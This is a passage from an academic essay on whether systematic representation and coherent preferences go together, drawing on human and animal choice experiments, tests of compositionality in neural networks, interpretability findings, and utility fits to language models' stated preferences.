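Nobody designed the minds of animals and people, so they offer a different test of whether systematicity and coherent goal-directedness go together. People can recombine thoughts freely. If that ability came with coherent preferences, people should choose more consistently than bees or birds, but some psychologists think they choose less consistently.

### Three meanings of "rational"

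Researchers comparing species often use the word "rational" for several kinds of success. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) describes three that the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished in 2006. In philosophy and psychology, a rational creature reasons well and forms its beliefs for good reasons. In economics, it chooses consistently, as if maximizing expected utility, however it arrives at its choices. In biology, it behaves in ways that maximize its fitness, roughly the success of its genes relative to others in the population. A couple who decide after careful thought never to have children may be rational in the first two senses but probably not in the third.

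The economic sense is almost the same as preference coherence. Good reasoning is more loosely related to systematicity. Reasoning well about many subjects presumably requires a mind to recombine its thoughts, but a mind can recombine its thoughts freely and still reason badly. Biological success doesn't correspond to either property.

### Why a simpler mind might choose more consistently

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that the axioms of rational choice are easier for creatures with simpler minds to obey. He had defended an earlier version of the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). Many experiments had found that people violate the axioms, while animals seemed largely to obey them. Stanovich gave three reasons to expect this pattern, which he did not consider a paradox.

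One reason people can look less consistent than other animals is that they respond to more of the context of a choice. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) describes someone who takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, because she thinks it impolite to take the last fruit of its kind. When there are equal numbers of both, she takes an apple. Her preference seems to reverse if an observer records only which fruit she takes. A monkey that didn't care about politeness would take its favourite fruit both times.

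Context may also explain the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain €1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of €5 million, an 89% chance of €1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of nothing replaces an 89% chance of €1 million in both options. The two preferences therefore violate the independence axiom. But anyone who wins nothing in the first choice has turned down a certain €1 million, and regret may make that outcome worse than winning nothing in the second choice.

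Stanovich's second reason is that people value actions for what they symbolize. Someone may drive an hour to vote in an election that one vote will not decide, because voting expresses loyalty to a cause. The same person may refuse to spend ten minutes on a petition that could well succeed. An observer who considers only the likely effects of these choices would find them hard to reconcile.

The third reason is that people evaluate their own desires. In *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, an essay for Big Questions Online, Stanovich imagines watching a documentary about Pakistani children who sew footballs instead of going to school. He vows that someone should do something. Two weeks later, in a sports shop, he finds himself avoiding the more expensive union-made ball, though he wishes he didn't prefer the cheaper one.

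Of the three reasons, this one depends most clearly on structured thought, because a preference about a preference contains one attitude inside another. But having both preferences doesn't violate any axiom, since one is about footballs and the other is about desires. He violates an axiom only if each preference sometimes decides which ball he buys when nothing else about the choice has changed.

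The other two reasons leave it unclear whether people are incoherent at all. If taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of many, the person at the fruit basket has consistent preferences. A complex mind may then be as coherent as a simple one, but an observer has to draw more distinctions to see its coherence.

### Circular preferences among students

*Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (May 1954) reports cycles that are harder to explain away. Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

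| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Seventeen students preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The holiday agent's two-out-of-three rule would produce exactly this cycle. If the students had chosen by tossing coins, about a quarter of them would also have produced a cycle, but about half of those cycles would have run in the opposite direction. All 17 actual cycles ran in the same direction. The other 45 students ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them in order of intelligence and 12 in order of looks.

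The students could presumably imagine any mixture of brains, looks and money, so the 17 are a human example of systematic representation without coherent preferences, at least among these three options. But such cycles may not last, since those in Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment faded over six sessions.

Wording can also reverse people's preferences. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who answered, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody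 would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently with the other wording.

In his essay for Big Questions Online, Stanovich blames mental laziness for such effects. People tend to accept the description they are given without working out alternatives. Someone who translated "200 saved" into "400 dead" could notice the conflict and resolve it. The ability to describe one outcome in two ways, which the robot arm lacks, makes the inconsistency possible but also helps people correct it.

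### Bees, jays and starlings

Honeybees and gray jays can violate the axioms of rational choice, which suggests that simple minds don't necessarily find these axioms easy to obey. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) tested how both species chose between two options, with and without a third. Adding the third option changed the animals' relative preference between the original two. Shafir and colleagues concluded that animals are not immune to the psychological effects that make people's choices inconsistent.

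A preference can weaken without reversing. An animal that chooses A over B 80% of the time, but only 60% when C is present, may still rank A above B, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not specify how often it should choose A. Transitivity is a more direct test of the axioms, and some animals fail that too. Waite (2001), in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, found that option *a* seemed to be worth less to jays when the alternative was *c* than when it was *b*. Waite also cites 1994 experiments in which some honeybees had intransitive preferences among artificial flowers.

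Some apparent violations may only reflect hunger. Experimenters can describe options to people, but animals have to learn by trying them, and what they eat while learning can change what they want. Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this with starlings that chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. During training the birds also met a third option that offered half as much food per second of waiting. This option had two versions, one of which left the birds better fed overall.

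Six starlings received no extra food to even out differences in how much they had eaten. They tended to choose the larger meal more often when they had eaten less, and some of their choices failed standard tests of consistency. Six others received extra food that evened out the differences, and their choices showed no significant violations. In a separate experiment, extra food changed the birds' preferences even without a third option. Groups of six are too small to rule out a weak effect of the third option itself, but hunger was enough to produce the apparent inconsistency.

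Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger also explains the results of an earlier experiment with jays. One group first chose between one raisin and three, while another chose between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 centimetres inside a tube and three raisins 70 centimetres inside another, where the birds presumably felt less safe. The second group was more willing to go deeper for three raisins. But those birds had collected only about 25 raisins each, compared with about 62 in the first group, so they had more to gain from taking the risk.

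Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals' choices. Bateson (2002) found no overall violation of transitivity in other starlings choosing between food sources, although adding a third option strengthened their preference for their favourite over their second choice.

### When inconsistency pays

Even a genuine inconsistency need not harm an animal. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, argue that consistent choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. Some animals keep trying poorer sources of food to check whether those sources have improved. This can make their choices look intransitive, but checking helps them in a changing environment. When an animal has three options, a poor one may also be a sign that food will be scarce, which is a good reason to choose differently between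 the other two.

In their example, a shopper with a long catalogue and little time follows a sensible but inconsistent rule. She looks only at the first and last items and buys the better one. When she compares items directly, she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. If the catalogue begins with *c* and ends with *b*, she buys *b*, although *a* is on another page. If the same items are reordered so that *a* comes first and *c* last, she buys *a*, although *b* is available. An economist who saw only her purchases would infer that she prefers *b* to *a* and also *a* to *b*.

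The rule is sensible only if her time is worth more to her than a better purchase. But if time counts as part of the outcome, her choices may be consistent. Zilhão notes in *Cognition and Rationality* that biologists can often make an animal's choices consistent by redefining its options or its utility function in this way. Calling the animal consistent may then be as trivial as finding a utility function for the twitching robot.

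Zilhão uses Kacelnik's distinction to argue that Stanovich confuses different senses of rationality. He reconstructs Stanovich's argument roughly as follows.

1. Living things generally behave in ways that serve their fitness.
2. Other animals have simple minds and live in simple worlds, and they find consistent choice easy.
3. Humans have complex minds and live in complex worlds, and they find consistent choice very hard.
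4. So the complexity of human minds breaks a link between fitness and consistent choice that holds elsewhere in nature.

Zilhão replies that there is no general link between maximizing fitness and choosing consistently. An animal that consistently maximized its fitness would, by definition, be consistent about something, but it could do this while choosing inconsistently between foods, and food choices are what experimenters observe. Humans are therefore not an exception that needs explaining, and Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no more consistent than people.

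That conclusion goes further than his evidence, which shows that animals and people both violate the axioms, but not that they do so equally often. The objection therefore does not refute a weaker version of Stanovich's thesis, that complex minds violate the axioms more often.

### Comparing unlike minds on unlike tasks

Measuring a difference in frequency would require comparable tests. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers as unfair. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) devised a version for chimpanzees, who almost always made selfish offers and accepted nearly any offer above zero.

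Zilhão cites this as a good example of animals seeming more rational than people. But a person who prefers getting nothing to accepting an insulting offer can satisfy every axiom. *Rationality and the illusion of choice* (Evans, 2014) similarly suggests that animals may seem more rational only because researchers judge people by the wrong standard.

The social setting differs too, since people usually play anonymously. Scientific American reports that people accept more offers if they can send the proposer a nasty note, and the chimpanzees' dealings with one another outside the experiment may have affected their answers in the same way.

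Tests of the axioms are also poorly matched across species. May's students chose between partners described in words, while starlings choose between meals they have already eaten many times. Practice made people more consistent in Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment, so some of the apparent gap between species may come from differences in training. A survey in which people rank animals, humans and AI models by intelligence and coherence avoids this problem, but it collects opinions instead of testing behavior.

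Comparisons across species can show that a combination of properties is possible, as May's 17 students do. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because humans and other animals also differ in language, memory, diet and social life. Humans and other animals may not even differ much in systematicity, since Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animal minds are systematic too. If they were right, Bateson's starlings are not an example of coherent choice without systematic representation. To test whether systematicity itself affects consistency, an experiment would have to change how a mind represents its options while keeping its desires, training and task the same.

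## Whether neural networks represent the world in recombinable parts

Researchers can run experiments on neural networks that they couldn't run on animals or people. They can choose everything a network learns from, read its internal activity, and change that activity to see what happens. But much of the evidence about systematicity in networks comes from behavioural tests.

### A network that learns small languages

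In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published an experiment that they presented as evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 100,000 puzzles. Each puzzle has its own hidden grammar for translating strings of made-up words into rows of colours. Some words stand for a colour, and others give an instruction, such as repeating the preceding colour three times. The network sees a few translated strings and has to translate new ones. It can't memorise what the words mean, because their meanings change from puzzle to puzzle. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that the network was as accurate as people on new strings and made some of the same kinds of error.

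In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) reran the trained network on its test puzzles, asking it each question ten times. On the three puzzles it did worst on, it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly. In the worst, "fep" meant "twice" and "gazzer" meant "three times", and the network often confused the two. The only example containing "fep" also contained "gazzer", but other examples showed clearly what "gazzer" did, so a systematic learner could at least have worked out that "fep" did something else.

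The test was also easier than it looked. If we ignore which made-up word has which meaning, 179 of the 200 test puzzles used a combination of instructions that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have solved many of them by remembering the pattern and filling in the new words.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports further cases in which the network translates a string correctly but fails on a slightly altered version of it.

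These failures show that the network is not perfectly systematic, but the three worst puzzles out of 200 are not typical. Millière and Buckner point out that the dispute depends partly on whether the network is compared with an ideal symbol system or with real people, who also make unsystematic mistakes. Woydt and colleagues add that one systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who accepted that such networks are possible, but a training method that reliably produced them would. Woydt and colleagues do not think Lake and Baroni's method is reliable enough.

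### Nonsense words and a long proof

*DecompSR* (2025) tests language models on spatial puzzles that require chaining several steps. One experiment replaced familiar words in the puzzles with nonsense ones. The models first saw five examples in both nonsense and English, without a word-by-word translation. The table shows the share of correct answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini.

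| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% |

A one-step puzzle requires no chaining, so o4-mini's fall from 99% to 51% presumably reflects trouble learning the new words. The decline in English as puzzles go from one step to five is a different weakness, which concerns productivity more than systematicity.

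In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested another reasoning model, o3-mini-high, on grammar. They told it that "glart" could mean a kind of alien or the act of pleasing. "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is then a grammatical sentence, meaning that aliens who are pleased by other aliens also please aliens. The model also accepted ungrammatical versions with one or three extra "glarts" at the end.

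Some of the other tests are less convincing. The model correctly rejected 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five that Murphy and colleagues consider grammatical. One of the three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense if Saul is a prize. Many people might reject that sentence too, and Murphy and colleagues had no human scores to compare with the model's.

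OpenAI has since superseded all three models (its strongest public model in December 2026 is GPT-6.2 Astra), so the scores are poor evidence about current systems.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that deep learning was hitting a wall in compositionality that more computing power alone would not readily overcome. A proof released in November 2026 counts heavily against the idea that networks cannot handle long compositional structure. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification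 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

A system that can produce such a proof can build very long structures out of reusable parts. But the proof doesn't show how Claude represents those parts internally. Lean also rejects invalid steps, so a system that often proposes them can still finish a valid proof if it keeps trying.

### What a passed test leaves open

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy language, invented by Gareth Evans, that shows why correct behaviour can have more than one explanation. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another knows 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. Both understand the whole language. To tell the two apart, Evans suggested introducing a new name in a single sentence. Only the speaker who knows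 the rule should then understand the name with the other nine predicates. One could also examine the speakers' internal states.

Evans's test works only if the tester knows which sentences the speaker has already encountered. Vegner and colleagues apply the same point to tests of networks, using Hadley's three levels of systematicity. One of their examples is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words that a network must translate into sequences of actions. The level SCAN tests depends on which commands are used to train the network.

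- **A random selection.** This probably tests only weak systematicity. Even if training includes just 2% of the commands, it is likely to show every word in every position.
- **Only commands with short translations.** Longer ones then require at least quasi-systematicity.
- **One word only on its own.** A network that has met "run" only as a complete command must understand "run twice and jump". This is meant to test strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses.

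Even the hardest version may not reveal much about representation, because other researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN.

Failures on these tests can also be misleading. In a later set of tests called COGS, networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but fail almost completely at building new structures. When researchers changed how the formulas were written without changing their meaning, the networks did much better, so some of the failures had come from the notation.

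Nobody outside the developer can easily check what text a large language model was trained on, and the amount of text makes it difficult even for the developer. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks trained for the purpose. The Riemann proof is new as a whole, but each step might require only weak systematicity, if the expressions in it are in positions where they often appeared in training.

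### Roles that any word can fill

Looking inside a network can resolve some of this uncertainty. Researchers often use probes, simple programs that they train to read a particular fact from a network's activity, but a probe can succeed even if the network never uses that fact. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer whose activity contained the hidden variables it needed for a new kind of problem, but it didn't use them and got the problems wrong. Researchers get better evidence by changing a representation and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

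In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama3-70B short sequences of arbitrary words. In some, the third word repeated the first (ABA), and in others it repeated the second (ABB). After seeing two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another.

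1. Heads in the early layers compare the words and mark each one's role, A or B.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict the role of the next word.
3. Heads in the later layers find the word that has this role in the current example.

To test the first two steps, they wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word had role A in one and role B in the other. Copying the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model's answer towards the first prompt's pattern. Since the word was the same in both, the activity must have carried information about its role. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero.

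This is evidence of structured representation, because any word can have role A or role B, just as John can be the one who loves or the one who is loved. The separation between role and word is imperfect, since the heads in the first two groups also carry some information about the particular word. The experiment has no bearing on goals, because the model only had to complete a pattern.

### Why some networks develop roles and others do not

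Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what would make a network systematic when an equally good network could have arbitrary gaps. Li and Webb (2026) propose varied training data as an answer in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. Then they replaced the average activity for one role with that for the other and measured how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer, which they call the flip rate.

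With 200 training examples, the network failed on new sequences and its flip rate was near zero, but with 100,000 examples the flip rate was 100%. Networks that learned two patterns with a vocabulary of 100 symbols handled new sequences well, but their flip rate was only 5%. Adding eight more patterns raised the flip rate to 95%.

The networks with the 5% flip rate behaved successfully without the expected mechanism. They may have had some other structured representation that this intervention missed. But when Li and Webb trained such networks on data in which every symbol had only one role, then reversed the roles, the networks failed. They had apparently learned which symbols went with which role instead of working out the roles from the sequence.

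Li and Webb also trained plain networks with no attention heads, and all five reached a flip rate of 100%. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on the design of transformers, although transformers learned the task in about half as many steps. These results support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that being a network doesn't guarantee systematicity, but weaken another part of their argument, because ordinary training can produce something like systematicity without an engineer building it in. The small networks reproduced only the first of the three steps in Llama3-70B, so varied data may not explain the other two.

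### Swapping parts of a thought

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for reusable parts in how a model processes ordinary language, which has subject matter, unlike the patterns ABA and ABB. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated part of the model with 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable concept. They then tested their explanations by changing activity inside the original model.

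When a language model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it output "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might have first identified the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in the model, suppressed them, and activated features for California taken from a question about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". So the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, although a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributes to the answer.

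In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. They could replace the features for the operation (opposite with synonym), the word (small with hot) or the language, and each time the model's answer fitted the change. The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is close to what systematicity requires, because the parts kept their function in new combinations. However, the replacement for the operation had to be unnaturally strong, at about six times its normal activity.

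Some parts of the model lack this structure. When it adds 36 and 59, one of its features works like an entry in a memorised addition table, linking numbers that end in 6 and 9 to a sum that ends in 5. But the same feature also helps the model predict the end time of an astronomical measurement and the year of a journal volume, so a memorised entry can be a reusable part of a larger calculation.

The examples of capitals and opposites show how the model finds an answer. They don't reveal a lasting goal, because the user's question determines what the model has to find.

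### Planned rhymes

Writing a rhyming couplet comes closer to pursuing a goal, because the model has to write a sentence that makes sense and leads to a suitable last word. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in that line, such as the "like" in "like a starving rabbit".

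They then changed the planned word by activating features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases, and it usually rewrote the rest of the line to lead up to the new ending. In the "grab it" couplet, the same change at other positions had no effect.

The model therefore represents an outcome in advance and chooses means to reach it, which is a small case of goal-directedness. But it pursues this outcome for only one line, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model ranks possible endings consistently. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their methods gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases, so the results show that these mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

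### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network with a more definite goal. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. One bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions.

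Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two facts about each square from the network's activity: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The combined readings from the network formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes dropped a route that would not work. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, its plans improved.

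The researchers tested whether the agent followed these plans by changing them. In puzzles designed with a short route and a long one, they altered the network's activity to mark the short route as one the agent would never take and to direct the agent towards the long one. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Changing the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

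The agent's plan in this experiment consists of separate entries for squares, which the researchers could change to form a different route. The agent still put the boxes on the targets after the change, so it kept its goal while using different means. Its plans also adapted to puzzles with extra boxes or with walls that appeared during play. Richens and colleagues had tested their method for recovering a world model only on agents built to have one, whereas this agent learned to predict the effects of its actions without a built-in world model.

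The network's design applies the same calculation to every square, so the engineers supplied some of the reusable structure. The square-by-square plan also doesn't show that the network can swap the roles of objects, as in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Like the robot with its table of moves, the network has only one aim, so it cannot have conflicting aims.

### Measuring both properties in one model

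No published study appears to measure both systematic representation and preference coherence in the same model. The closest is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies a language model moving towards a goal on a grid. The model did worse on harder grids, but changes that kept the difficulty the same had little effect. Probes found a rough map of the grid in the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal, and its moves were mostly consistent with that map. When the model reasoned before moving, its activations came to encode less about the map and more about the next move.

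That study measures goal-directedness and looks for representations that could support it. But a rough map may not have parts that the agent can recombine, and being good at reaching a goal is not evidence that the agent ranks outcomes consistently.

A direct test could build on Li and Webb's networks. When Li and Webb kept training networks with small vocabularies long after the networks had mastered the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. The same network therefore solved the task first without the symbol-like mechanism and later with it. If researchers also trained such a network to choose between options, they could compare how consistent its choices were before and after the mechanism developed. They would need a control network that received the same extra training without developing the mechanism, because practice alone might make choices more consistent, as it did for the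 people in Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment.

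## Whether language models have coherent preferences and pursue goals consistently

Researchers can ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, even if nobody has compared those outcomes before, so they can test its preferences on a scale that would be impossible with animals or human participants. But a model may state consistent preferences without acting on them. Some researchers have therefore tested whether a model's stated preferences affect its work, and others have measured whether it makes the same mistakes each time.

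### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

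They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the function has to allow for noise. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and the property right has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of such numbers predicts most of a model's choices, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

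As models became larger, the fit improved steadily and cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with about a quarter for random answers. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 0.5% would leave about 100,000 cycles. The fitted function is therefore a good approximation at best.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models value lotteries. They fitted a utility to each gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the possible results, weighted by probability. Expected utility theory requires the two to be equal, and the gap between them was smaller in more capable models. The gap also shrank with capability when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for example when the gamble was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential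 election and the possible results were wins by particular candidates.

Another test used 20 short scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. More capable models tended to value the starting points as means to the results. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that it depended on information about causes that the models had learned.

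Probes could also recover the utilities from the models' internal activity, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted function did. This suggests that the models represent how good an outcome is, but probes alone can't show that the models use this information or build it from reusable parts.

Mazeika and colleagues took the growing decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness. But an indifferent agent satisfies completeness too, and a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that two outcomes are incomparable. Combining results from the two orders of the options can also hide position bias. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent even though its answers depend only on the position of the options.

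A language model that answers one kind of question consistently may not be consistent on another kind. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny favouring any country if asked directly.

GPT-4o's preferences about money over time also followed a pattern that can lead an agent to reverse its preferences. Its answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose an agent divides the value of a sum by 1 + *n*/2 for a wait of *n* months. It prefers €100 today to €120 next month, because the later sum is worth only €80 to it now. But it prefers €120 in 13 months to €100 in 12 months, because these are worth €16 and about €14.30 to it now. If it still uses the same curve after 12 months, it will prefer the €100.

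Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they rejected any investment clearly worse than another on offer. However, changing an option's position could change how much a model valued it. Adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two, as a third option did for Shafir and colleagues' bees and jays. The order of preference stayed fairly stable, with instability only when two options were almost equally good.

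Buchanan and Foster also retrained one model to have an attitude to risk that they chose, and its choices then closely matched that attitude. Developers can therefore deliberately change at least some of these preferences.

### Extending a preference to new cases

A good fit shows that a model chooses as if it had a utility function, but only over the outcomes in the test, just as the robot arm's list covered only 16 objects. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and created six variations of each by changing one valued feature, three worse than the original and three better. Together with the original, these form a seven-step ladder, which for a generator could run from one that barely works to an excellent one.

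The reasoning behind the test is simple. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved A to the original, it should also prefer the improved A to B. Ajayi and colleagues compared every step of 100 ladders with the same 30 statements about other matters, 20 times each. For each ladder and statement they recorded seven win rates, the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. A model passes if its win rate never falls from one step to the next:

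*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇.

A curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the sixth rate were 60% instead of 75%, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the sixth version less often than the slightly worse fifth one. Each model produces 3,000 such curves, and its score is the share that pass.

The table shows results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest. The middle columns give the share of correct answers when the researchers asked a model to choose directly between two steps of the same ladder.

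| Model | Direct choices, reasoning off | Direct choices, reasoning on | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95.8% | 98.5% | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4% | 99.2% | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models scored higher when they reasoned before answering, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Scores did not rise steadily with size, since the middle-sized model scored highest both with and without reasoning. Of all the models tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

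Not every model benefited from reasoning. GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned. Ajayi and colleagues also warn that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a model can rank a fixed list with almost no cycles and still apply its values unevenly when someone changes an item on the list.

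Of the preference tests described here, this one comes closest to testing systematicity and coherence together. To pass reliably, a model must understand a familiar outcome with one feature changed, a modest kind of recombination, and then value the new version in line with the old one. The direct choices help to separate these two requirements. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 put two steps in the right order 99% of the time, so it evidently understood which version was better, yet 59% of its curves contained a reversal. It seems to have trouble valuing the new cases consistently rather than understanding them.

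That would make GPT-5.4 similar to the holiday agent, though far more capable. The evidence is weaker, however, because anyone can read the holiday agent's code, whereas Ajayi and colleagues measured behaviour and did not examine how the models represent the steps. Making a feature stronger or weaker is also easier than swapping the roles of John and Mary.

The pass mark is also stricter than the axioms of preference. In the example with the dip, the model still chooses both the fifth and the sixth versions over the comparison statement more than half the time, so its preferences contain no cycle. One different answer in 20 is enough to cause such a dip. On average, a curve that only rises or only falls accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates, so many failures may be small. But Ajayi and colleagues report that the models' win rates were mostly near 0 or 1, so some failures may be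 complete reversals.

The test is also lenient because a flat curve passes. A model that chooses the ladder's outcome every time, from the worst version to the best, passes because its win rate never falls. That may be reasonable if even the worst version is much better than the comparison statement. But a model that chooses each version exactly half the time also passes, although it ignores every improvement. An agent with one of Thornley's preferential gaps might behave this way. Opus 4.6 had the highest score but was the least responsive to improvements. Its curves were notably flat on average, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable rise, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning off.

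The ladders are imperfect too. Another language model, GPT-5.5, checked 146 ladders to see whether each step changed only the intended feature. Nine clearly passed at every step, 22 clearly failed, and the rest were inconclusive. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders that passed their other checks. Results for particular subjects can also rest on very little data. GPT-5.4 with reasoning passed on 90% of curves about life and species but only 10% of those about religion, and all the religion curves came from a single ladder.

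### Offering a model what it prefers

Goal-directedness requires an agent to act on its preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These answers are still only stated preferences, and they don't show whether the models would act on them.

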